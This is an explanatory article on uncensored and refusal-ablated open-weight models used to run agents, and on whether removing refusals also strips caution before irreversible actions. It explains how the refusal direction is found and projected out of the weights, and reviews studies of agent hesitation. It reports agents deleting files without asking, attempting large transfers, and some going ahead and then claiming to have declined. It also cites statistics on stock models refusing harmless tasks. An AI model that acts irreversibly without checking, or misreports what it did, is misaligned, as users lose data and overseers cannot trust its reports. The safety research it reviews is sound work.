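# Uncensored and Refusal-Ablated Models as Agent Backends: Does Removing Refusals Also Remove Caution?

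## What uncensored models are and why people run agents on them

An uncensored model is a copy of a publicly released language model that someone has altered to refuse fewer requests. People use these models for security research, fiction or crime, or because they are tired of refusals that make no sense to them. Some connect the model to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files and sending messages. An agent can permanently delete data. Unaltered models sometimes ask for confirmation before doing so, and removing refusals might also remove this caution.

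### Open weights, safety training and refusals

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main products on their own servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are the best-known families. Many of these models fit on a personal computer, especially after quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each weight at lower precision but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

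Before release, developers train their models to decline certain requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of altered models on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements of sample answers to train a second model that scores answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on people's judgements. Both methods produce a model that refuses dangerous requests, such as how to make nerve gas, but still answers harmless ones.

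A refusal is when a model declines a request because it classifies the request as harmful or disallowed. An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. A stock model is a model as its developer released it, with its refusal training intact.

Uncensored variants of a stock model come in two kinds:

- **Further-trained variants.** Someone continues the training with examples in which the model complies with requests that it used to refuse. This can be cheap: *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that needed only 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe prompt it had rejected.
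- **Abliterated variants.** Someone edits the weights directly, so that the model can no longer express its refusal direction, the direction in its internal activations that separates requests it refuses from requests it answers. The editor needs no sample answers, and automated tools now do the job in minutes.

Both kinds of model usually comply with unsafe requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The altered models' other responses were not all refusals, because the study also counted gibberish and software errors as non-compliance.

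### What an agent is

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, runs its tool calls and may require the user's approval for some of them. Hugging Face's guide *Local Agents with llama.cpp* describes the usual way to run both on the user's own hardware. One program serves the model, and a second program, the agent, sends prompts to the first and has access to the user's files and terminal.

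Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, built a simple agent harness. An opening message lists the available tools and the format for calling them, and the task follows. The model replies with a tool call, such as the name of a file-reading tool and the file to open. The harness runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation, which the model uses to produce its next call. This repeats until the model calls a special tool that delivers the final answer. The tools could send email, transfer cryptocurrency and delete files, all of which are hard to undo.

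Suppose someone asks such an agent to clear out an old backup drive, and it finds a locked archive. The user has forgotten the password but asks the agent to try the six or seven they used at university. A stock model might class this as password cracking and decline, leaving the job unfinished even though the archive belongs to the user and opening it would hurt nobody.

Wrongful refusals are uncommon in ordinary work. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) gave regular agent tasks to seven stock open-weight models, and six of them wrongly refused between 0 and 0.8% of the tasks. The seventh, a small model called Gemma4-4B, wrongly refused 15.7%.

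Refusals do seem to lead to more refusals, however. When the researchers planted earlier refusals in the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 0% to 5.4% after three of them and to 14.8% after twenty. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate hardly changed and stayed below 1%. Twenty planted refusals is an artificial number, but an agent carries its history from step to step, so a user who has hit one or two refusals may be right to feel that the model has become more likely to refuse. The tasks were also ordinary ones. Rates could be a good deal higher for security or medical work, so the average may understate how often people who do that work are refused.

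### How many uncensored variants there are

Lermen and colleagues found 771 models on Hugging Face with the suffix "abliterated" in October 2024. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report published by WXXI News, gives a figure of over 6,000 abliterated models on the site, up from about 600 in 2024. The two 2024 figures differ, presumably because the searches were run at different times of the year or used different terms. Either way, the number of models grew roughly tenfold in under two years.

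*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), published in September, is the latest broad count and also covers further-trained variants. The researchers searched Hugging Face by keyword, crawled the accounts of known producers, and found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is one project page with its files). They then used GPT-5 to sort the candidates, and 12,360 were related to removing safety training. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies for smaller machines, 547 were blends of several models, and 178 were datasets. Fewer than three in ten of the 12,360 repositories therefore hold an original uncensored model, so citing that total as the number of models is a large overstatement.

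Totals also depend heavily on the search terms. In August 2025, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal use, reported 17,104 "uncensorship-related" models from the same site. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* counted 8,608 repositories a month later, although the number of uncensored models had not halved.

Download counts are also a poor measure of users. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, compared with 38.4 million at the time for a single stock model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face publishes no figures per user, and a person who sets up a new machine or rents another cloud server downloads the same model again. The study could not get download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

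Counts can also be too low, because people get models from other places, such as the registry of Ollama, a program for running models at home. One publisher there, huihui_ai, lists an abliterated Qwen3 with 175,300 downloads and a tag for tool use. Nobody can count the variants that people make on their own computers and never upload. The label "uncensored" is also used loosely. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced two models that answer on certain restricted topics but, according to the company, still refuse harmful requests.

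None of these numbers reveals how many uncensored models run as agents, which is the number that would matter most here.

### How they reach agents

*Qwen3.8-27B-OBLITERATED*, published by dn2k on Hugging Face, is an abliterated copy of one of Alibaba's models and had 743 downloads in the preceding month. Its page opens with setup instructions for the agent programs Pi, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. These instructions suggest, but don't establish, that the publisher intended the model for agents.

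That conclusion would be wrong, or at least unsupported. Chungulus's *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* repackages the stock model without changing its behaviour, and its page has the same instructions for the same three programs. So does the page for Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, a far more popular repackaging. The original repository from Qwen, the developer, has instructions for several ways of running the model but none for agents. The most likely explanation is that Hugging Face generates the text from the file format, and that formats for home computers get the agent instructions whether or not anyone has altered the model's refusals. The instructions do show that a person who has found an uncensored model can give it access to a terminal by pasting only a few lines.

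Software written for the purpose is better evidence of intent. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to an uncensored model. That count includes applications that merely recommend such a model and ones that only chat. *Abliterated Tool-Use Agent*, a hobby project by Bigbarry, is a more specific example, though it shows only that at least one person wanted an agent with an uncensored model. It is a short script that lets an abliterated Qwen3 run shell commands and write files on the user's machine. Its documentation calls the option that switches off shell commands the "safer mode".

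Companies have begun to sell access to uncensored models too. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models. By the following spring, Featherless' *Huihui-Qwen3.6-27B-abliterated* (2026) listed an abliterated model for hosted use with tool calling, and the startup Abliteration had published a guide to running OpenClaw agents on its model, *Using OpenClaw with abliteration.ai* (2026). SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use the service through a browser or connect their own software, and can set their own limits in a moderation layer.

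### Why people choose them

Nobody seems to have surveyed people who run agents on uncensored models. The closest thing to systematic evidence is *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. The researchers sorted remarks by theme and counted 34 about censorship, about half as many as about data and licensing. Of those 34, 26 argued generally that models shouldn't be censored. One poster said that uncensored models reason better. The analysis only covers what people on one forum chose to argue about, and people who pick an uncensored model out of mild annoyance may never post about it.

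Everything else is anecdote, and it covers several quite different motives.

Of the reasons people run these models, convenience matters most for accidents. *What does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether an ordinary enthusiast can get a model that doesn't refuse. An altered model saves users from having to get around refusals with trick prompts in every conversation. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* suggests that the company Abliteration is seeking similar customers, developers who find mainstream safeguards too sensitive. Its example is Anthropic's Fable 5, which drew complaints in June 2026 for refusing harmless requests that touched on cybersecurity or biology.

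Fable 5 is a closed model, though. Users who leave it out of frustration could try a stock open-weight model first and see whether the problem persists. Going by the rates in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, it often won't for everyday tasks. Some users may be removing refusals they would rarely have encountered.

Other people have professional reasons. Security researchers want a model that will imitate an attacker, and Abliteration advertises its service for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weak points. Others object on principle, including Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for abliteration and complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable.

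Some people also misuse uncensored models. WXXI News mentions a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack, and a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* is devoted to criminal use. Cases like these get most of the public attention, but nobody knows what share of users are criminals, because uncensored models mostly run on private machines where no developer can see the requests.

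The person with the backup drive, who is none of these, wanted an archive opened and replaced the model after its second refusal. On its website, as quoted by Gizmodo, Abliteration promises such customers that apart from refusals "everything else is left alone", and it lists reasoning, coding and agentic strength among the things that carry over, but not caution. The new model tries the old passwords without refusing and starts clearing the drive, then reaches a folder that looks like a duplicate of another but isn't. The stock model might have checked the contents, or named the folder and asked before deleting it. Does removing refusals also make a model less likely to do so?

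## How refusals are removed from a model

Whether removing refusals also removes caution depends partly on what else the edit removes. No part of a model is labeled "refusal", so whoever edits it has to work from examples, and the requests that models refuse differ from ordinary ones in many ways besides being harmful.

### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the current vector. This running total is called the residual stream. The model uses the total after the last layer to choose the next token.

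Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the residual stream, so that the further a vector extends in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept figures in what the model is doing. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction for refusal, and most abliteration is based on their method. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the residual stream just after each instruction, before the model started its answer. They then averaged the vectors for each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, which gave a vector pointing from harmless requests towards harmful ones.

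Each layer and token position gives a slightly different vector, so the researchers had many candidates per model. They kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts. Removing that vector had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and other behaviour had to change as little as possible.

They repeated this on 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had almost always refused, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga and explained that the poses could strain the body.

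That explanation matters here because Gemma treated yoga as dangerous as well as declining. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Removing only the readiness to refuse would do little harm to the person with the backup drive, but removing some of the model's sense of danger might harm them.

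### The projection

Call the residual stream vector x and the refusal direction r, scaled so that its length is 1. The dot product r·x, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, measures how far x extends along r. Abliteration subtracts exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5).

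- r·x = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7
- r(r·x) = 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)
- x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new vector has no component along r, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. If we start from x = (2, 1) instead, r·x is 2, so the formula subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and the result is again (0.8, −0.6). The two starting vectors differed only in how far they extended along r. If (5, 5) came from a harmful request and (2, 1) from a harmless one, the later layers now receive the same vector for both.

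A program can do this subtraction while the model runs, at every layer and every token, and the user can switch it off. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights has the same effect. Each layer produces its contribution to the residual stream by multiplying by a matrix, W. Removing the component along r from every column of W gives a new matrix, W' = W − r(rᵀW), where rᵀ is r written as a row. The output of W' has no component along r, whatever the input. Once every matrix that writes to the residual stream has been edited this way, the model can't produce that direction.

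This makes the change permanent. The edited weights are an ordinary model file and have no setting that turns the direction back on. No one can calculate the old weights from the new ones, because many different starting points give the same result, as (5, 5) and (2, 1) did. The simplest way to undo the change is to download the stock model again.

The edit is also unconditional. It applies whether the user asks for malware, a poem or a tidier hard drive.

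### What later work corrected

The claim that refusal has a single direction now looks too simple, though it is probably a good approximation for some models but not others. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies that found refusal spread over multiple directions, including one in which removing several worked better than removing one. But another group found that supposedly distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect when it added or subtracted them. In Llama-3-8B, one dominant direction seems to govern refusal, while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, only adjust it.

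Young's own experiments gave similar results. He edited older and newer releases from several model families and counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each edited model still refused. Before editing, OLMo-2-32B and its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, refused almost equally often. After an edit by one method, OLMo-2-32B refused 3.6% of the prompts and Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65.0%. The two Mistral Small releases showed no such increase. Part of the difference may arise because Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output after the edited matrix, which lets some of the deleted direction back into the residual stream.

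Which layers are edited also matters. Arditi and colleagues had found that changing two or three middle layers could be enough to remove refusals. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) edited 24 models with 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They found that editing so few layers wasn't enough in many newer models, especially very large ones, because refusal was spread across more of the layers.

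How a developer trains a model to refuse may also affect how easily its refusals can be removed. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of one small model that differed in their safety training. The version that kept its refusals best had been trained on filtered text, unsafe passages rewritten as cautionary ones, labels for harmful material and sample refusals. Versions with fewer of these ingredients tended to lose more refusals.

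The same researchers report that Qwen3 lost none of its refusals, but I wouldn't read this as robustness.

Before looking for a refusal direction, they subtracted each prompt set's own average from its activations. As they describe it, this step cancels the difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. The edit may therefore have missed that direction. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who did use the difference, cut refusals by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B.

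### Why the edit can take more than refusal

Arditi and colleagues took their harmful instructions from collections compiled to test safety training, and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in topic, tone and style as well as harmfulness, so subtracting one set's average from the other's captures all of these differences. Hadetskyi and colleagues likewise point out that every prompt pulls the direction towards its subject as well as towards harm.

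The selection step only partly protects against this. It favours a vector that controls refusal without much changing the other behaviour the researchers checked, but a vector that passes can still encode something they didn't check for.

How much the projection weakens another trait depends on the angle between that trait's direction and r. Suppose the model represents a trait along the direction (0, 1). With r = (0.6, 0.8) as before, the projection turns this into (−0.48, 0.36), which has a length of 0.6, so the trait loses 40% of its strength. A trait at right angles to r loses nothing. The method does not guarantee that refusing and asking are at right angles, and later experiments address the angle between them.

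One remedy is to match the topics. Hadetskyi and colleagues at Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model for authorised attack testing, paired requests to carry out attacks with questions about how such attacks work and how to prevent them. On their own test prompts, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests then fell from 100% to 7%, while it still refused 75% of requests about violence and all requests for explicit content. The method separated cybersecurity from other topics much less cleanly on prompts from public test sets, where cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%.

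Kimi K2 was also an exception. Across all 24 models, the cybersecurity prompts reduced refusals of misinformation requests most, by an average of 22.3 points, compared with 15.5 for cybercrime and 8.2 for copyright. The prompts usually reduced refusals on another topic more than on the one they targeted, and in some models copyright refusals increased. The researchers speculate that some kinds of refusal are easier to remove.

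Matching the topics of the harmless prompts to those of the harmful ones may not always work, either. Young cites an experiment by Petrov in which topic-matched prompts produced no working refusal direction. This is hard to reconcile with the Kimi K2 result, although the models and prompts differed. If Petrov's finding holds up, the usual direction may work partly because the harmful and harmless prompts differ in topic.

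Newer variants of abliteration try to limit the damage in other ways. Some first remove from r its component along the average harmless activation, so that the edit leaves that component alone. Some restore each row of the weight matrix to its original size, because subtraction shrinks the rows and weakens the signals passing through them. Others also remove known directions for style or ability from r. A more recent approach adjusts each matrix without using a refusal direction, so that its outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless prompts, while its outputs for harmless prompts stay the same.

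Automated tools try many edits and look for one that leaves few refusals and hardly changes the model's responses to harmless prompts. But the tool that Young tested compares only the first token of the edited and original models' responses, and its harmless prompts are ordinary chat instructions. This check wouldn't detect an agent that starts a long job exactly as the original model would but behaves differently at the fortieth step, when it is about to overwrite a folder.

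### Further training

Further training doesn't require anyone to find a direction. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the trainer's compliant sample answers more likely.

When a model is trained further on sample answers that comply with requests, it also learns other features of those answers. If they are short, it will tend to give short answers. If they all start on the task immediately and none asks what the user meant, the model may learn that too, although the trainer only wanted to remove refusals. Abliteration can damage habits that lie close to the refusal direction, whereas further training can change any habit that the examples show or leave out. Further training could also preserve caution if the trainer included examples in which the model agrees to a task and then checks before deleting something.

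There is little direct evidence on the side effects of removing refusals. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and others in which training away a model's safeguards lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They also cite studies in which training on entirely harmless data weakened refusals. Those results are more worrying here because the change was unintended. Training could also unintentionally make a model less likely to ask for confirmation before it acts.

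There is some evidence that training can suppress a behaviour without erasing it. In one experiment that Arditi and colleagues mention, researchers trained a model to be less toxic, then restored the toxicity by rescaling a small number of weights. This doesn't help a user much, because an agent whose caution is suppressed will still delete a folder that it should have left alone.

### What researchers have measured

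The figures in the rest of this section all come from abliterated models, so they may not apply to further-trained ones.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, had about as legitimate a reason to remove refusals as anyone could. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use local models to translate and summarise rulings, some of which describe sexual violence in detail. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of such tasks in a test built from the most severe passages. After abliteration it refused none. The researchers also ran general tests before and after the edit:

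| Test | What the score measures | Stock model (%) | Abliterated model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless prompts refused | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests complied with | 14.5 | 55.5 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 71.5 | 64.4 |

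The edit did what the court needed, but it removed refusals indiscriminately. Over-refusal fell by 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 41 points. A publicly available abliterated copy of the same model complied with 82.5% of the HarmBench requests, so two variants of one stock model can differ greatly.

Scores for knowledge, common sense and instruction-following barely changed, but TruthfulQA scores fell. Arditi and colleagues found the same pattern, with TruthfulQA drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. They point out that the benchmark's questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to what models refuse to discuss. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the edit changes answers on topics close to those models refuse, as well as the refusals themselves.

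Wuhrmann and colleagues also measured two milder habits. The share of responses with a disclaimer about sensitive content fell from 7.9% to 5.1%, so the edit eliminated refusals but left most disclaimers in place. This is modest evidence that a model can stop refusing and keep other cautious habits, although adding a warning to a finished translation is very different from stopping before a deletion. The stock model also seemed to omit or soften explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% after the edit. These figures are less reliable because the automatic judges often disagreed about what counted as softening.

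Removing refusals can reduce a model's mathematical ability more than its knowledge. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four tools on 16 models, but had before-and-after ability scores for only three of the models. The largest loss and the largest gain on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both came from Yi-1.5-9B, which scored 70.9% before editing, 52.1% after one tool and 72.4% after another. Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some mechanisms. But the paper gives model-by-model refusal counts only for the tool that caused the large loss, so the tool that raised the score may have removed fewer refusals.

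Young's 2026 study is broader, covering 42 edited models and five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction-following. The average score changed little, by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Needless refusals of harmless prompts fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. Young then tried a correction for the rescaling problem in Gemma and OLMo models. It removed more refusals from Gemma-4-31B but lowered the model's average score by 21.4 points and its score on one programming test by 53 points. That edit had passed the first-token check, so the check can miss severe damage as well as subtle changes.

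Results also vary by chance. When Young repeated ten of his edits with a different random starting point, the share of harmful prompts that the edited model refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. A downloaded abliterated model is the result of one such run, and another run with the same tool might have produced a model that behaves noticeably differently.

Claims that abliteration has no side effects usually rest on much less evidence than this. Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that their edits don't affect general capabilities because MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points, but MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", as many tools do. This method is unreliable even for measuring refusals. In Young's 2025 study, it classified 72.2% of answers as non-refusals, while a trained classifier put the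 figure at 95.7%, mainly because many answers complied but kept their safety language.

Counting refusal phrases also doesn't measure hesitation. If an agent asks which of two folders the user meant, its reply contains no refusal phrase and counts as compliance, just as deleting one of them would. The ability tests don't measure hesitation either, because they score answers to questions and give the model nothing it could destroy. A variant could match its stock model on all of these tests and still have stopped asking before it deletes files.

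## Where an agent's hesitation comes from

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The largest folder on the drive takes up 180 gigabytes, has the unhelpful name "old_phone" and may hold the only copy of the family's photographs. The agent could respond in at least five ways:

- It refuses, on the grounds that it shouldn't tamper with personal files.
- It asks a clarifying question, such as which folders the user still needs.
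- It makes a confirmation request, in which it names the folder, warns that deletion is permanent and asks whether to go ahead.
- It makes an extra check, for example by opening the folder and searching the drive for other copies of its contents.
- It deletes the folder immediately.

If an agent refuses to delete a folder of photographs to free up disk space, the photographs are safe but the disk stays full. Clarifying questions, confirmation requests and extra checks are forms of hesitation, in which the agent accepts the task but pauses before doing something it can't undo. They solve different problems. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) treats a missing fact and a missing permission as separate reasons to ask, since an agent can know which folder the user means and still not have permission to erase it. An extra check doesn't interrupt the user, but it only works if the answer is on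 the machine, so a search could find a second copy of the photographs on the same drive but not one at the user's sister's house.

A request to "free up some disk space" is harmless, so refusal training on harmful requests may not cover it. If a model with only that kind of training paused before deleting photographs, the pause would be a side effect. Hesitation can also come from other training, or from text and software outside the model.

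### What training can teach

During training, developers can reward a model for asking what the user meant by an ambiguous request. Ordinary training may instead discourage such questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding agents for finished tasks favours the ones that act, because asking a question doesn't complete a task.

A model can also be unsure without asking for clarification. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person described a piece and a model had to pick it out of 24 similar ones. When asked separately how likely each piece was to be the right one, the model gave less certain answers as the descriptions became vaguer. Yet during the puzzle GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 on 16.7%. These are closed models,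 and a misplaced puzzle piece does no harm, but the result suggests that an edit could reduce hesitation by damaging either the model's estimate of its own uncertainty or its habit of acting on that estimate.

Training can also take place in simulated environments with tools. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models this way in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. At each step the model writes a plan and may then write a safety check that covers, among other things, whether the action is irreversible. The check can recommend going ahead, changing the plan, asking the user or refusing. The researchers ran each task four times, used another language model to compare the runs in pairs, and gave higher rewards to runs that won more comparisons. The comparisons favoured a run that stopped early over one that stopped only after doing damage.

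This cut Phi-4's refusals of harmless agent tasks from 43% to 19% and halved Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour. The tests covered harmful tasks, malicious instructions hidden in tool output, ordinary tool use and privacy leaks, so they don't show whether the models became more likely to ask before deleting a folder. Agarwal and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models that refuse unsafe requests in chat often comply when the same task involves tools. If refusal training doesn't carry over reliably even to harmful agent tasks, it seems a weak basis for caution in harmless ones.

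Everything a model learns in these ways is in its weights, so editing the weights can change it. A model trained by the method above learns to ask questions and to refuse through the same safety check, so an edit aimed at its refusals might well affect its questions too.

### Instructions, notes and approval steps

Developers also write rules about irreversible actions. They can train a model to follow these rules or put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model before the user's request. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a system prompt that lets the agent edit files and run tests freely but requires confirmation before it deletes files, drops database tables or overwrites unsaved work. The agent must also investigate unfamiliar files before deleting them, since they may be the user's work in progress. An agent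 that followed this rule would open "old_phone" first.

Editing the weights can't erase this text, but it could make the model worse at following the text. Stock models follow explicit rules well. Pochampally gave models from five families a written policy and a task, such as permanently deleting a draft report. When the policy required approval, the models acted without it in only 2 of 600 runs. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, asked for approval in 98.3% of its runs under that policy, and Qwen asked every time.

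Text can remove hesitation as well as add it. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of agents that draw overly broad lessons from harmless interactions, describes an agent that asks before deleting a to-do file. When the user tells it to just handle it and not ask, the agent saves a note that this user prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts. The researchers then test the agent on an unrelated job, cancelling a duplicate appointment. With such a note on file, a stock model could delete the photographs. A fair comparison of a stock model with its uncensored variant therefore has to give both the same notes and system prompt.

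Approval steps in the harness don't depend on the model. The harness can hold every deletion until the user approves it, however the model's weights have been edited. But users can defeat this safeguard by turning approvals off or by no longer reading the prompts. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals are surely sensible, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) includes a report from someone whose agent repeatedly deleted configuration files, and who had approved each deletion without reading the prompt.

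The harness also affects what happens when the model itself hesitates. In tests by Ji and colleagues, Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, but in only 10.5% of runs in another harness, OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run, without asking anything. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) likewise found that the same models behaved very differently in different harnesses. Someone who changes the harness and the model at the same time could easily attribute a change in behavior to the wrong one.

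### How often stock models hesitate

*AGENTABSTAIN* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) is the broadest test so far, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version changes a single detail of the request, the environment or the tools so that the agent should stop. For example, a necessary fact may be missing, two files may contradict each other, or the stakes may be too high to proceed without asking. The agent passes the second version if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. It gets credit for the pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

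The researchers ran 17 models. On average, they handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have stopped. The six open-weight models were about as good as the closed ones at acting (81.2% compared with 79.6%) but worse at stopping (53.1% compared with 62.4%). The two groups mostly ran in different harnesses, but the gap remained when the researchers swapped harnesses for four models.

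When the agent should have stopped, the runs ended in four ways:

| What the agent did | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9 |
| Held back without clearly telling the user | 17.8 |
| Went ahead | 19.7 |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have declined | 2.6 |

The last row covers 115 runs, about half of them by OpenAI models. That is a small share, but in such a run the user with the photographs would lose the folder while the agent reported that it had left it alone. The user would then have no reason to try to recover the files while that might still be possible. Because of runs like these, researchers can't measure hesitation from an agent's final message alone and have to check what its tools did.

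Agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending or deleting, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. When the reason to stop emerged during the task, in 74% of failures the agent had read it in a tool's output and continued anyway. Three models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

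Liu and colleagues count both refusals and questions as stopping, so their scores don't show how often the models asked questions. Two other studies measured this. In one, Ji and colleagues wrote 69 routine jobs for software administrators, such as deleting old branches of a project, and worded each in 32 ways, from precise to very vague. They turned off approval steps in the harness. The open-weight DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs and acted in 83.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model, asked in 38.3% or 44.5% of runs, depending on the harness. No model refused in more than 2.5% of runs.

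The agents asked more often when the target was less clear, but hardly reacted to how much damage a mistake could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs on a contained system and in 64.0% on a shared or live one. Ji and colleagues attribute this to an unclear target giving the agent an obvious question to ask, which danger does not. If that is right, an agent clearing a disk is more likely to ask which folder the user means than whether the user is sure.

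Pochampally ran 48 short tasks with simulated tools, five times per model. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user in 1 of 239 valid runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 11 of 240 and Qwen 3.6 27B in 12 of 209. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 48 of 240. Some of the tasks didn't call for a question, so the ideal number is well below 240, but GPT-OSS-20B certainly asked too rarely.

The same models were more cautious when they only had to judge an action. When shown a proposed action and asked what to do, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of cases, compared with 4.2% when it had to do the task itself. Making an action irreversible also reduced models' approval rates by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. It isn't clear why models were less cautious when acting, because the two tests differed in several ways at once. But asking a model whether it would check before deleting a folder is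 evidently not a reliable way to tell whether it will.

So far, open-weight models seem to hesitate very little. A test by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, complicates this. A user asks the agent to do something permanent to one record, such as cancelling the flight reservation of a named person, but two reservations match the name. In one version the agent's search lists both. In another it shows one and gives the total as two, so the agent has to search again to see the other. Across 36 models, the agents took the action in 20% of runs when the search listed both records and in 54% when it only counted the second. The averages hide enormous differences between open-weight models:

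| Stock model | Acted with one match (%) | Acted with two matches, both listed (%) | Acted with two matches, one only counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 88 | 81 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 96 | 18 | 95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 | 3 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95 | 6 | 51 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

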